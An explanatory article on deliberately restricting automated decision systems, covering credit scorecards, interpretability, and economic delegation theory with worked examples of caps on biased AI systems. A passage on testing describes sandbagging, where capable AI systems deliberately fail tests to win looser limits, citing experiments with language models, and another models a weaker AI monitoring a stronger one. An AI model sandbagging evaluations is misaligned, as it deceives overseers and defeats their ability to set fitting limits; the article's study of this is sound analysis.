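# Choosing simpler or more restricted automation for high-stakes decisions

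## What it means to limit an automated system on purpose

Banks, courts, stock exchanges and welfare offices leave many decisions to software, sometimes with a person giving final approval. Whoever buys or builds the software can use the most powerful system available, choose a simpler one, or restrict what the powerful one may do.

Consumer lending shows the choice at its plainest. A lender can score applicants with a table of about a dozen lines, in which each fact about a person adds or removes points. It can also use a more accurate machine-learning model that nobody at the bank is able to read. Scorecards became the industry's default by the 1990s and still hold that place in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing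 Decision Net Benefit*, built an even shorter one from the records of 150,000 borrowers. It estimates the risk that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years, and it has five lines:

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 10 × the share (capped at 1.5) |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
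| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Any previous late payment of 30 days or more | +9 |

A 40-year-old who uses 60% of her credit limit and has three open accounts, no mortgage and no late payments gets 6 points. A second table assigns a risk of 2.8% to any total up to 9. A single payment a month late, at any time in her recorded past, would raise her total to 15 points and her risk to 26.8%. A lender that flags everyone above 10% would flag her only if she had the late payment, and she could check the sum herself.

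The rival model in the same study, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, each up to four questions deep. Each step is simple, but the model is hard to follow because there are so many steps and the effect of one late payment can depend on the answers to other questions.

### The basic terms

Handing loan decisions to either model is delegation, which means giving a person or machine the power to decide or act on one's behalf. The bank is the principal, the party that delegates and bears the consequences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work.

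A scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read and follow its whole calculation. An opaque model is too complex, or too secret, for a person to follow from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, lists both sources of opacity, and they call for different remedies. A vendor can end secrecy by publishing the formula, but publishing a model made of 100 decision trees does little to help a reader follow it. Secrecy seems to matter a good deal in practice. In the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of responding firms already used AI. Among firms using it or planning to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology and 34% a complete one, according to the news site DIGIT, and the Bank attributed this to greater use of models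 from outside suppliers.

An audit can work on an opaque system without anyone inspecting its internal workings. Someone other than the people who run the system examines its behaviour, for example by feeding it test cases and comparing the results.

To compare predictions, analysts often use the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a borrower who goes on to fall behind) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On borrowers held back for testing, a four-factor scorecard that Chi and Birbil built by the same method reached 0.8413 and XGBoost reached 0.8388, which is practically a tie. The comparison probably favors the scorecard, because the researchers had simplified the data for both models, reducing age to a yes-or-no question and treating all degrees of lateness as the same. A complex model's advantage comes from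 using such detail. The AUC also doesn't account for where a lender sets its cutoff or whether a bad loan costs more than a lost customer.

### Capability and authority

A system's capability is how well it can perform and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Its authority is what it may do without someone else's approval. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the machine and permission as something that depends on where the machine works, whom it serves and who oversees it. A robot fit to run a warehouse unattended has the same abilities in a care home, but it does not automatically have permission to work unattended there.

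Employers have long limited what staff may do on their own, so an engineer may know how to do a job and still need a signature first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to AI agents, which are software that plans and takes actions toward a goal. Under its scheme at ExxonMobil, reviewers grade what a system can do on a five-step scale, and the grade limits the permissions it can receive. Within that limit, they choose how much the system may do, on a separate five-step scale, after weighing the damage an error could cause and whether anyone could reverse it.

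One of the company's systems helps engineers with the roughly 20,000 field reports they must review each year in its oil and gas operations. It can query databases and run equipment-sizing calculations by itself, but it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo the mistake once wrongly sized equipment is down the well. Another system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, but a person must approve the consequential repairs. Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of their scheme to later work. The two cases are evidence that a company can run capable systems with reduced authority, but they don't show whether it benefits from doing so.

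A system with little capability can also be highly autonomous. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of a program that has only a calculator and works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. They regard autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from capability. Zheng and colleagues accept this in principle, but in their table the least capable class of system may only respond when a person calls on it.

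Denying an automated system the right to decide may limit its influence less than it appears to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while a manager keeps the formal right to decide. How much an advice-only rule protects the oil company therefore depends on how its engineers use the advice, especially whether they have the time and knowledge to reject it.

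Capability also has more than one dimension. More than a hundred researchers and officials, who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, distinguish autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). In their examples, a robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence, while AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is highly intelligent within that domain but has neither generality nor autonomy. They consider both systems easy to control, and expect the hardest problems from systems that combine all three properties. Intelligence and generality together correspond to capability as defined above, while autonomy is closer to authority, since designers can grant or withhold it.

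Dividing a system's capabilities into dimensions such as autonomy and generality suggests that a principal can often give up one and keep the rest. However, this division addresses the danger of losing control of a system, and institutions also face other risks. A credit model with little autonomy and hardly any generality can still turn away thousands of people who would have repaid.

### Four places to put a limit

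A principal can limit the form of the model. The strictest version is a scorecard, and a looser one is a complex model whose predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise. FICO, which produces the best-known American credit scores, describes a middle course in *Can unconstrained AI/ML expand access to credit?* Its analysts use machine learning to find patterns in the data but do not let it set the final weights. The company has an obvious interest in defending scorecards, but its practice is a real example of a firm choosing to use less machine learning than it could.

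Another option is to leave the model unchanged and restrict its actions. An action limit is a bound on what a system may do, such as a spending cap, a price band or a list of permitted tools. In an example from *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), recommending a change to a firewall, which filters a network's traffic, requires different authority from deploying the change. The paper calls for stating explicitly which actions the system may take, under what conditions, on what evidence, and with what provision for review or rollback. It adds that the system must not set these bounds itself while running.

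An automatic halt, by contrast, restricts nothing until something goes wrong. The best-known example is the circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move past a set threshold. In machines that cannot safely just stop, such as aircraft, a simple, well-verified fallback controller can take over when a more capable one nears an unsafe state. Either way, the designer has to choose in advance what to measure and where to set the threshold, and a danger that does not show up in that measurement will not trigger the halt.

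The last option is to keep decisions reversible. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. They would apply stricter controls to actions that nobody can undo. Zheng and colleagues similarly compare a coding agent, whose changes a team can roll back, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. Reversibility has what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. But reversibility only helps if somebody notices the mistake while there is still time to correct it.

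These limits are independent, so an institution can combine them or get one right and neglect the rest. For example, it may use a fully readable scorecard but have no one reconsider the refusals. An opaque model may do fairly little harm if it can only place files in a queue for review.

### Leaving the machine out

The strictest limit is to make the decision without the system. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) uses the term algorithmic resignation for an organisation's deliberate choice to withhold algorithmic help in defined situations and rely on human judgement instead. The reason may be technical, such as a case that falls outside the system's training data or high uncertainty in the system's output. The choice may also depend on the user. A hospital could show predictions to junior doctors and withhold them from senior ones, or do the reverse if senior doctors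 are overconfident. It may also depend on the setting, so a law firm might permit a chatbot for internal research but bar it from client work. Milder versions still provide the output but attach a warning.

Resignation is selective, and the organisation plans it in advance. By contrast, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes abandonment, in which the people in charge discontinue a harmful system altogether, usually after complaints from people with less power.

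Bhatt and Sargeant expect deliberate limits on automation to bring savings, a better reputation and easier legal compliance. Their point about compliance is sound. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and on their reading a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved cannot influence the result. Removing the machine's output from some decisions is one way to ensure that a human makes them. The expected savings are more doubtful, because they depend on who takes over. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. All the judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation before overriding it, so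 the result does not carry over directly to judges working without an algorithm, but it does count against assuming that human judgement is the safe default.

### What a limit buys and what it costs

A major benefit of limiting a system is predictability. Under the five-line scorecard, turning 52 takes off two points regardless of what else is in the applicant's file, and the lender can work out how any applicant would be treated before anyone applies. Some errors are also easier to find in a readable model. Anyone who looks at the scorecard can see that it assigns the same nine points to a payment one month late and a payment three months late, and can ask whether this is sensible. A similar flaw in a model made of 100 trees might go unnoticed for years.

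Limiting a system also improves contestability, the ability of the affected person to challenge a decision. A bank that refuses someone because of a credit score has to explain which characteristics of the credit record counted against them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows why this is harder for models built from many decision trees. A scorecard's points connect each characteristic directly to the score. In a tree model, a characteristic's contribution also depends on which other applicants the bank uses for comparison. A different comparison can change which factor counted most against the applicant, who may then have no single main reason to dispute.

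Limiting the actions an automated system can take also limits the loss it can cause. If a purchasing system can spend at most $10,000 a day, its purchases can't cost more than that in a day, however badly the model performs. Improving the model's average accuracy can't guarantee such a limit.

Simpler models can make worse decisions. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) compared XGBoost with logistic regression, the statistical method behind most scorecards, on the same American credit data. The machine-learning models were up to 2% more accurate. In simulations, this raised approvals by as much as 4% without raising the lender's default risk. At 2023 volumes, 4% would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages. These are upper figures, and they come from a dataset that tracked repayment for only 12 months. Restricting a system's actions also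 causes delays, since an engineer has to read the recommendation before anything happens, and a trading halt holds up sound orders along with bad ones.

Limiting an automated system often harms people other than those who chose the limit. A bank that keeps its scorecard has a model it can defend to a regulator, but it will refuse some applicants whom a better model would have approved, and they will probably never learn that such a model existed.

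Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict, so limiting the model's form would sacrifice little in many applications. FinRegLab's results suggest that in lending the limit does reduce accuracy and leaves some borrowers worse off. Others would accept the complex model but rely on outside audits or tightly restrict what the system may do. They disagree partly about how much accuracy is lost and partly about whether outsiders can check a system that nobody can interpret.

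## When a restriction pays: the theory of delegation

Economists began studying this kind of choice in the late 1970s, with people as the delegates. Bengt Holmström asked how much discretion a principal should give to someone who is better informed but may be biased. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) calls this the classical question of the field. In Holmström's problem, the delegate knows the situation and the principal does not. Their aims differ somewhat, and the principal cannot correct this with bonuses or fines. The principal can only decide in advance which actions to permit, and the delegate then picks the permitted action it prefers.

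The permitted actions form the delegation set. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) writes the problem as a single maximisation, in which the principal chooses the set that gives it the highest expected payoff, given that the delegate will pick the action it prefers from that set. "Bias" here means the distance between the action the delegate prefers and the one the principal would want, not unfairness.

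*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm entering a new market. The local manager knows how much is worth investing, but prefers to invest more than headquarters would because he wants to run a bigger business. Headquarters wastes his knowledge if it fixes the budget itself, but overspends if it lets him decide.

According to the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), Holmström worked out when the best delegation set is a single interval, such as "anything up to $1 million", and showed that the delegate should get more discretion as its preferences move closer to the principal's. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) described the best sets more generally and found that an interval is optimal when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. They applied the theory to regulating a monopolist who knows more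 than the regulator. Intervals are convenient for restricting software because a cap is about the easiest limit to program.

### What a cap is worth

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the standard version of the model to AI systems. This doesn't require assuming that software wants anything, since a "preference" can be shorthand for a regular pattern in its choices. In each case the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The system sees θ and, if unrestricted, chooses θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

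Suppose a bank lets software set credit card limits. If the bank had full information about a customer, it would choose a limit between $0 and $10,000. The software has this information, but its vendor trained it to increase card spending, so it sets every limit $2,500 too high. On the model's scale, b is 0.25.

With full discretion, the software is wrong by 0.25 every time, so the loss is 0.0625. If the bank ignores the software and gives everybody $5,000, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The bank therefore does better using the software without restrictions than ignoring it.

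A cap of $7,500 is better than either. Customers who should have less than $5,000 still get $2,500 too much, because the cap does not affect them. Everyone else gets $7,500. The right limits for this group run from $5,000 to $10,000, so the cap is too generous for half and too strict for the other half, and the group's average loss is only 0.0208. The average loss over all customers is 0.0417, a third less than under full discretion.

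The best cap is right on average for the customers who hit it. For a cap ā between b and 1, the expected loss is āb² − 2b³/3 + (1 − ā)³/3. When b is at most 0.5, this loss is lowest at ā = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with a fixed action of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
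| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.5, discretion adds nothing. The best cap is 0.5, and the software's preferred choice is above it in every case, so it always chooses 0.5, which the bank could have done alone. Once b passes about 0.29, full discretion is worse than the fixed action, so a bank choosing only between those two would reject the system. With a cap, the system remains slightly useful until b reaches 0.5. A system that errs on the low side needs a floor instead, and the same arithmetic applies in reverse.

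In practice the bank will not know b exactly, but moderate errors in the cap add little to the loss. With a bias of 0.25, a cap of 0.65 or 0.85 instead of 0.75 raises the loss only from 0.042 to about 0.044. A cap of 0.50 is a serious mistake, since it loses as much as no cap. For any b up to 0.5, half of the possible gain comes from a cap at 1, which forbids only limits above $10,000, which no customer should have. The bank can impose that cap without estimating the bias.

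### A rough rule against a biased expert

The same formula shows when to do without the better-informed system. Suppose the bank also has a simple scoring rule that makes mistakes but has no bias. Even though the software has perfect information, the rule beats the capped software if the rule's mean squared error is below b² − 4b³/3. If the software's bias is $2,500 (b = 0.25), the rule's typical error (the root of the mean square) on the credit limits must be less than about $2,040. If the bias is only $1,000, the typical error must be less than about $930.

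A scorecard can also be biased, and one designed by the bank's sales department may lean the same way as the software. The bank can combine the two by using the scorecard's estimate to set a separate cap on the software for each customer. If the caps are set well, this is at least as good as using either one alone, since the bank could still set the same cap for everyone or permit only the scorecard's answer. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess study the case of a regulator choosing on behalf of the public, who faces a similar comparison with the bank as the biased delegate.

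### Predictable and unpredictable systems

If the principal does not know the bias b, the expected loss under full discretion is the average of b², which equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the bias. Uncertainty about a system's bias therefore adds to the loss, just as a known bias does.

Suppose a bank is choosing between two products. The first is opaque, with a 90% chance of having no bias and a 10% chance of having a bias of 1, which would add $10,000 to every credit limit. The second always has a bias of 0.2. The first product's average bias is half the second's, but its expected loss under full discretion is 0.10, with 0.01 coming from the mean and 0.09 from the variance. The second product's loss is 0.04. If the bank has to give its software full discretion, it should buy the second product.

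If the bank can impose a cap, the ranking reverses. The best cap for the predictable product is 0.80, which reduces its loss to 0.029. The best single cap for the opaque product is about 0.76, which reduces its loss to about 0.019. If the opaque product is unbiased, this cap affects only the top quarter of cases and adds little loss. If it is badly biased, it always chooses the cap, and the expected loss is about 0.15 instead of 1. The bank can therefore restrict what a system may do instead of requiring a system whose behaviour it can predict.

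However, this conclusion is sensitive to the chance of the large bias. If that chance is 20% rather than 10%, the opaque product loses 0.032 under its best cap, and the predictable one is again the better choice. The averages also don't show the worst single error, which is 0.76 for the capped opaque product and 0.20 for the predictable one. A principal who could not survive one very large error should not rely on this comparison.

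The bank would still benefit from being able to read the system after imposing a cap. If the bank could find out which version of the opaque product it had bought, it would leave the unbiased version alone and replace the biased one with a fixed limit. The expected loss would fall from 0.019 to about 0.008.

Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" more narrowly, to mean how certain the principal is about the bias. They prove that a single cap is at least as good as any menu of permissions matched to what systems report about themselves, provided that no possible bias is larger than 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. The best cap then equals that same expression. The opaque product above breaks the condition, so its cap of 0.76 comes from direct calculation. They also find that, for a given average bias, more uncertainty can reduce the loss, because the cap limits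 the loss from bad outcomes while good ones still benefit from discretion. In their example with an average bias of 0.31, this happens once the standard deviation passes about 0.22.

Being able to impose a cap can therefore change which system is worth building. In one of their examples, a developer can lower a system's average bias only by making the bias harder to predict. A principal that must give the system full discretion would choose an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If it could impose the best cap, it would accept a standard deviation of about 0.20 to get the average down to 0.28.

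### Whether testing helps

Bergemann and colleagues study testing a system of unknown capability before choosing its cap, where capability c means the highest action the system can carry out. Their key assumption is that a strong system can fail a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, but a weak one cannot pass a test that is beyond it. They cite experiments in which language models sandbagged after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

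Whether the test helps depends on how bias changes with capability. Suppose bias grows with capability, as in their example b = 0.4c − 0.1. A system with a capability of 1 has a bias of 0.30 and should have a cap of 0.70, while one with a capability of 0.8 has a bias of 0.22 and should have a cap of 0.78. The stronger system can then get the looser cap by deliberately scoring 0.8. Any schedule that gives higher scores tighter caps has this problem, so in this case the principal can do no better than to give every system the same cap, and the test doesn't help.

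If bias falls as capability grows, the principal can set each system's cap according to its test result. With b = 0.5 − 0.4c, the system with capability 1 gets a cap of 0.90 and the one with capability 0.8 gets 0.80. The looser cap would serve the weaker system's objective better, but that system cannot pass the harder test. The principal does as well as if it had known each system's capability and bias. In a mixed case, where the systems in the middle are the most biased, the best policy gives them a common cap and loosens it only for systems that demonstrate high capability.

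The negative result applies to systems that change how they perform on a test because of what the result will lead to. An ordinary credit model doesn't do this, although a vendor who wants a sale might tune it to the test. When scores haven't been manipulated, the bank can give stronger systems tighter caps. The value of testing depends entirely on whether real AI systems become more or less biased as they improve, which Bergemann and colleagues do not try to establish. They also consider only caps, which are not always the best permissions in this setting.

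### Letting an overseer set the limit

A principal may also delegate the choice of limit to someone who understands the system better. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' models, a weaker AI system monitors a stronger one. The monitor knows the stronger system's bias but is also biased itself.

In their numerical example, the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the strong system has a bias of either 0.3 or zero. If the monitor can only approve or reject the strong system, it approves in both cases, and the principal loses 0.09 when the system is biased. If the monitor can choose which actions to permit, it caps the biased system's actions at 0.9. The principal would have preferred a cap of 0.7, but the loss still falls to 0.063. The unbiased system needs no limit, but the monitor prefers slightly higher actions than the principal does, so it imposes a floor of 0.2 and creates a loss of 0.003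 where there had been none. The principal therefore benefits from giving the monitor this wider power only if the probability that the strong system is biased exceeds about 9%. Giving an overseer more precise controls can leave the principal worse off, even when the overseer has better information.

### Not knowing which cases are common

All the figures so far assume that every value of θ is equally likely. He and colleagues drop this assumption and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. They prove that, for any bias up to 0.5, no fixed delegation set beats full discretion by this standard. Any fixed rule that still responds to the delegate's information exposes the principal to the full bias at some value of θ.

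This weakens the case for caps less than it seems to. With a bias of 0.25, the largest loss in any single case is 0.0625 under both full discretion and the cap of 0.75, and the cap lowers the average loss if cases are evenly spread.

He and colleagues find a better rule that involves chance. The delegate can always take a low default action, but never one in a range just above it. Above that gap, there may be a further range of permitted actions, whose ends the principal draws at random. The gap stops the delegate from nudging routine cases upwards, because the next permitted action is too high to be attractive unless the case calls for it. They compare this to a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer, or a much higher one for an exceptional candidate. By their formula, the random rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.167 when b is 0.5, but only from 0.0625 to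 0.059 when b is 0.25. With a moderate bias, that gain hardly seems worth having to tell customers that their credit limits were set partly at random.

The best way to limit several decisions at once also depends on what the principal knows about the cases. A purchasing system could have a cap on each order or one budget for all of them. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, describe Frankel's result that when cases are independent and follow known bell curves, it is best to limit a weighted sum of the actions. This works like a budget, since restraint in one decision allows more freedom in another. McGovern, Napp and Zheng show that if the principal knows nothing about how the cases are distributed or related, and the preferences are similar across decisions, linking the decisions does not improve the worst-case guarantee over limiting each one separately.

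### Delegating one kind of task or everything

A cap limits how far a system may go in one kind of decision. A principal can also limit which kinds of decision it delegates. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* and find a large difference between delegating one type of problem and delegating all of them.

They begin with a delegate that shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. Dorst and colleagues proved earlier that the principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if it "totally trusts" the delegate. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the delegate expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the principal comes to expect at least that amount too.

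Herrmann and colleagues then allow the values to differ as well. They prove that delegating everything now requires near-perfect alignment, meaning that once the principal learns what the delegate believes and values, it must rank the available actions as the delegate does. For the proof, suppose the principal and the delegate would rank two actions differently in some set of circumstances. One can then construct a decision in which only those two actions are available and the choice between them matters only in those circumstances. The delegate will choose the wrong one, so the principal should not delegate that decision. Because delegating everything includes delegating that decision, a single disagreement rules it out.

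This result depends largely on the assumption that "everything" is delegated. The proof requires a set of possible actions rich enough to build such traps, and no bank delegates every conceivable decision. The result is more relevant to general-purpose AI agents, whose owners cannot list in advance what the agents will have to decide.

Delegating one kind of task is much less demanding. In their example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. The delegate will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes he is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if he says 60% and certainly stay dry if he says 40%. If a bet that pays $1 for rain costs 90 cents, he will turn it down even when his estimate is 60%, although she would want him to take it if she knew his estimate. Even so, letting him decide is at least as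 good as deciding by herself at any price. Asking for his estimate and then placing the bet herself would be better still, but the comparison leaves out that option. The result therefore supports delegating over ignoring an expert, but it doesn't much help in choosing between delegating and asking for advice.

Herrmann and colleagues add a factor that the cap model lacks, which they call reach: the range of problems that a delegate can take on. In their example, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes with uncertain payoffs, and Bob has access to the same three and two more. They have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box if its average payoff is not negative. Alice's average payoff per box is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9, only because his two extra boxes have good payoffs. If Bob kept 1 for himself each time, his interests would conflict with Alice's, but she would still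 average 0.9 by delegating to him, more than the 0.67 she gets on her own.

The example may make reach look better than it is, since neither of the extra boxes can lose money. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that greater reach can also expose the principal to much worse options. An AI agent that can move money or send messages has more ways to help than one that can only write a report, but it can also get into situations the principal would never have faced. Taking away a tool removes both the extra ways to help and the extra risks. The principal has to judge whether the situations a tool opens up are better or worse on average than the ones the agent would otherwise face, and there is no general answer in the theory.

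### What the models assume away

The cap model assumes that the system always knows the right action. Real systems make mistakes, and under full discretion the variance of these mistakes adds to the squared bias in the loss. If a simple rule's errors are not much larger, the case for it is stronger than it appears from the figures above.

Limits may also affect how much the delegate knows. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that giving a delegate more effective control encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. Tight limits can therefore leave the delegate less informed. Ball and Gao (2024) show that a gap in the permitted actions can have the opposite effect, because it makes staying uninformed less attractive and so gives the delegate a reason to investigate. These effects matter most for people and for the firms that build software.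 A finished credit model does not gather more information when its limits change, but its vendor may invest less in data that the bank will not let the model use.

The right action may also depend on what the delegate does. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon model a delegate whose conduct affects the state of the world. A trading program that moves prices with its own orders is an example. A cap on its orders changes both the market and the program's response to it, so 1 − b may no longer be the best cap.

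The quadratic loss treats errors in both directions alike and lets many small errors count as much as one large one. It also places all actions on a single line from low to high. Credit limits and order sizes fit this description quite well, but changes to a computer program have no obvious order, so an institution has to decide separately which kinds of change to permit. Even where actions can be ordered, the cap has to be enforced. The model makes forbidden actions impossible, whereas a purchasing system with a limit per order might split a large order into several small ones.

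The basic model also assumes that the principal sets the rules only once. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a principal might revise the rules after seeing how the system behaves. Being able to revise them gives a cautious start an option value that none of these figures include.

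## Interpretable credit scoring and what it costs in accuracy

In the delegation models, a rough but unbiased rule can beat a better-informed system, provided the rule is not too rough. Credit scoring offers good evidence on how rough simple rules are, because researchers have repeatedly fitted simple and complex models to the same borrowers and compared the results. The loss in accuracy from using a simpler model ranges from almost nothing to more than five AUC points (0.01 each), depending on the data and the kind of simplicity the lender requires.

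### How a scorecard works

Scorecards work with odds. If nine borrowers repay for every one who defaults, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1. Logistic regression assumes that the natural logarithm of these odds is a sum with one term for each characteristic:

ln(odds) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a characteristic of the applicant, and the method estimates each β from data on past borrowers. Because of the logarithm, a characteristic that halves the odds subtracts the same amount from every applicant's total.

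Scorecard builders usually sort each characteristic into bins and replace the raw value with the bin's "weight of evidence". *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* defines this as the logarithm of the bin's share of all good borrowers divided by its share of all bad ones. Suppose a bank has records of 9,000 people who repaid and 1,000 who defaulted. If 450 repayers (5%) and 300 defaulters (30%) had two or more late payments, that bin's weight is ln(0.05/0.30), or −1.79. The regression multiplies this weight by a coefficient, which tends to be below 1 when other characteristics carry some of the same information. With a coefficient of 0.8, the result is −1.43.

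Few loan officers think in logarithms, so the bank converts the result into points:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds), where factor = 20 / ln 2 ≈ 28.9

With this factor, every 20 extra points double the odds. The offset only determines where the scale starts. If the bank wants 600 points to mean its average odds of 9 to 1, the offset is about 537. Two or more late payments then cost 28.9 × 1.43, or 41 points. The rest of this invented scorecard might look like this:

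| Characteristic | Points (everyone starts with 600) |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | none +16; one −16; two or more −41 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30% +12; 30–70% −3; over 70% −22 |
| Years as a customer | under two −10; two to five 0; over five +9 |

An applicant has two late payments, uses half of her credit limit and has been a customer for seven years. She scores 600 − 41 − 3 + 9 = 565, which means odds of repayment of about 2.7 to 1, or a 27% risk of default. The bank lends to people with at least 600 points, so it refuses her. The card also shows that her late payments led to the refusal. Without them she would have had 622 points and a loan. Using less of her credit limit would have brought her only to 580, and she already has the maximum for her time as a customer.

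Odd choices are also easy to see in a scorecard. An example in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) gives 2 points to an applicant whose income is missing and none to one with a monthly income of 6,000. There may be a sound statistical reason for this, but applicants could learn to leave the income field blank.

A simple scorecard may fall outside the European Union's AI Act. The act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but it covers only systems with a "capability to infer". Poretschkin finds that the European Commission's guidance on logistic regression supports two opposite readings. The case for calling a scorecard AI is stronger if the data, rather than an analyst, determine which characteristics it uses.

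### Curves, pairs and one-way rules

A scorecard assigns points for each factor without regard to the others, so it can't treat heavy use of credit as harmless in someone with a long clean record but as a warning in someone who has just missed a payment. Its bins also create jumps, so an applicant who uses 71% of her credit limit scores 19 points lower than one who uses 69%.

An additive model replaces the bins with curves:

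ln(odds) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model built from many small decision trees. Each tree uses only one characteristic and corrects some of the error that earlier trees left. The software adds up all the trees for that characteristic into a single curve. The bank can plot every curve and read off what each characteristic contributed to an applicant's score, without having to read the trees themselves.

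The model can also include terms for pairs of characteristics, such as f(credit use, late payments), each shown as a surface or contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that these surfaces are often too irregular to check against what experts know. The software Koike tested also allows five pairs per characteristic by default, so a lender using 20 characteristics might have 100 surfaces to inspect.

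Lenders may not need so many pairs. None of Koike's six datasets is about credit, but on the three with a yes-or-no outcome, adding pairs raised the explainable boosting machine's AUC by only 0.001 to 0.008. On a bicycle-rental dataset, by contrast, adding pairs halved the typical error. A lender could start with single curves and add a pair only when it clearly improves the predictions.

A bank can still use ordinary boosted trees under monotone constraints, such as the rule that predicted risk must never fall as late payments rise. When splitting borrowers by late payments, the software rejects any split that would give the group with more late payments a lower predicted risk. It also bounds the predictions further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse the order. Since every tree satisfies the rule, their sum does too.

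This guarantees that an extra late payment will never help an applicant, which is useful to a bank that has to defend its decisions. It doesn't make the calculation readable, because the effect of the late payment can still depend on everything else in the file. Rudin describes such models as only "lightly constrained" on a spectrum of interpretability.

### The claim that accuracy need not suffer

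Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as credit files. Rudin argues that complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones on such data once analysts have prepared it properly.

The technical argument for this rests on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When the number of records is limited, many models may fit them about equally well while making different predictions about individuals. If the set is large and varied, some of its members are probably close to a simple function, which is then likely to be accurate enough to belong to the set too.

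Rudin offers this as a conjecture, and whether it helps a lender depends on the margin. A scorecard that trails the best model by two AUC points is in the set if the margin is three points but not if it is one. A lender therefore can't use the argument to decide how much accuracy to give up, because setting the margin already decides that. The set also tends to shrink as records accumulate, since more data can rule out models that once looked equally good. A bank with millions of borrowers therefore has less reason to expect a simple model in the set than a bank with a thousand.

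A good simple model can be hard to find, even if one exists. Rudin describes a method that searches for scorecards with whole-number points between −10 and 10, balancing fit against the number of characteristics used. With ten characteristics, there are about 17 trillion possible cards. Specialised algorithms can now solve problems with a moderate number of characteristics within minutes, whereas rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression to such small whole numbers tends to lose accuracy.

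The argument is weakest for images, text and other data without ready-made features. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and responds with a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. This network is about as accurate as the opaque network it is based on. A person can see that it matched one bird's throat to another's but can't follow how it calculated the similarity, so the network isn't readable in the way a scorecard is.

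In lending, the closest equivalents are free text, networks of connected borrowers and long streams of account transactions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which deep learning did very well with such data. A bank can still reduce the data to a few readable features, such as the average balance before payday, but it may lose information.

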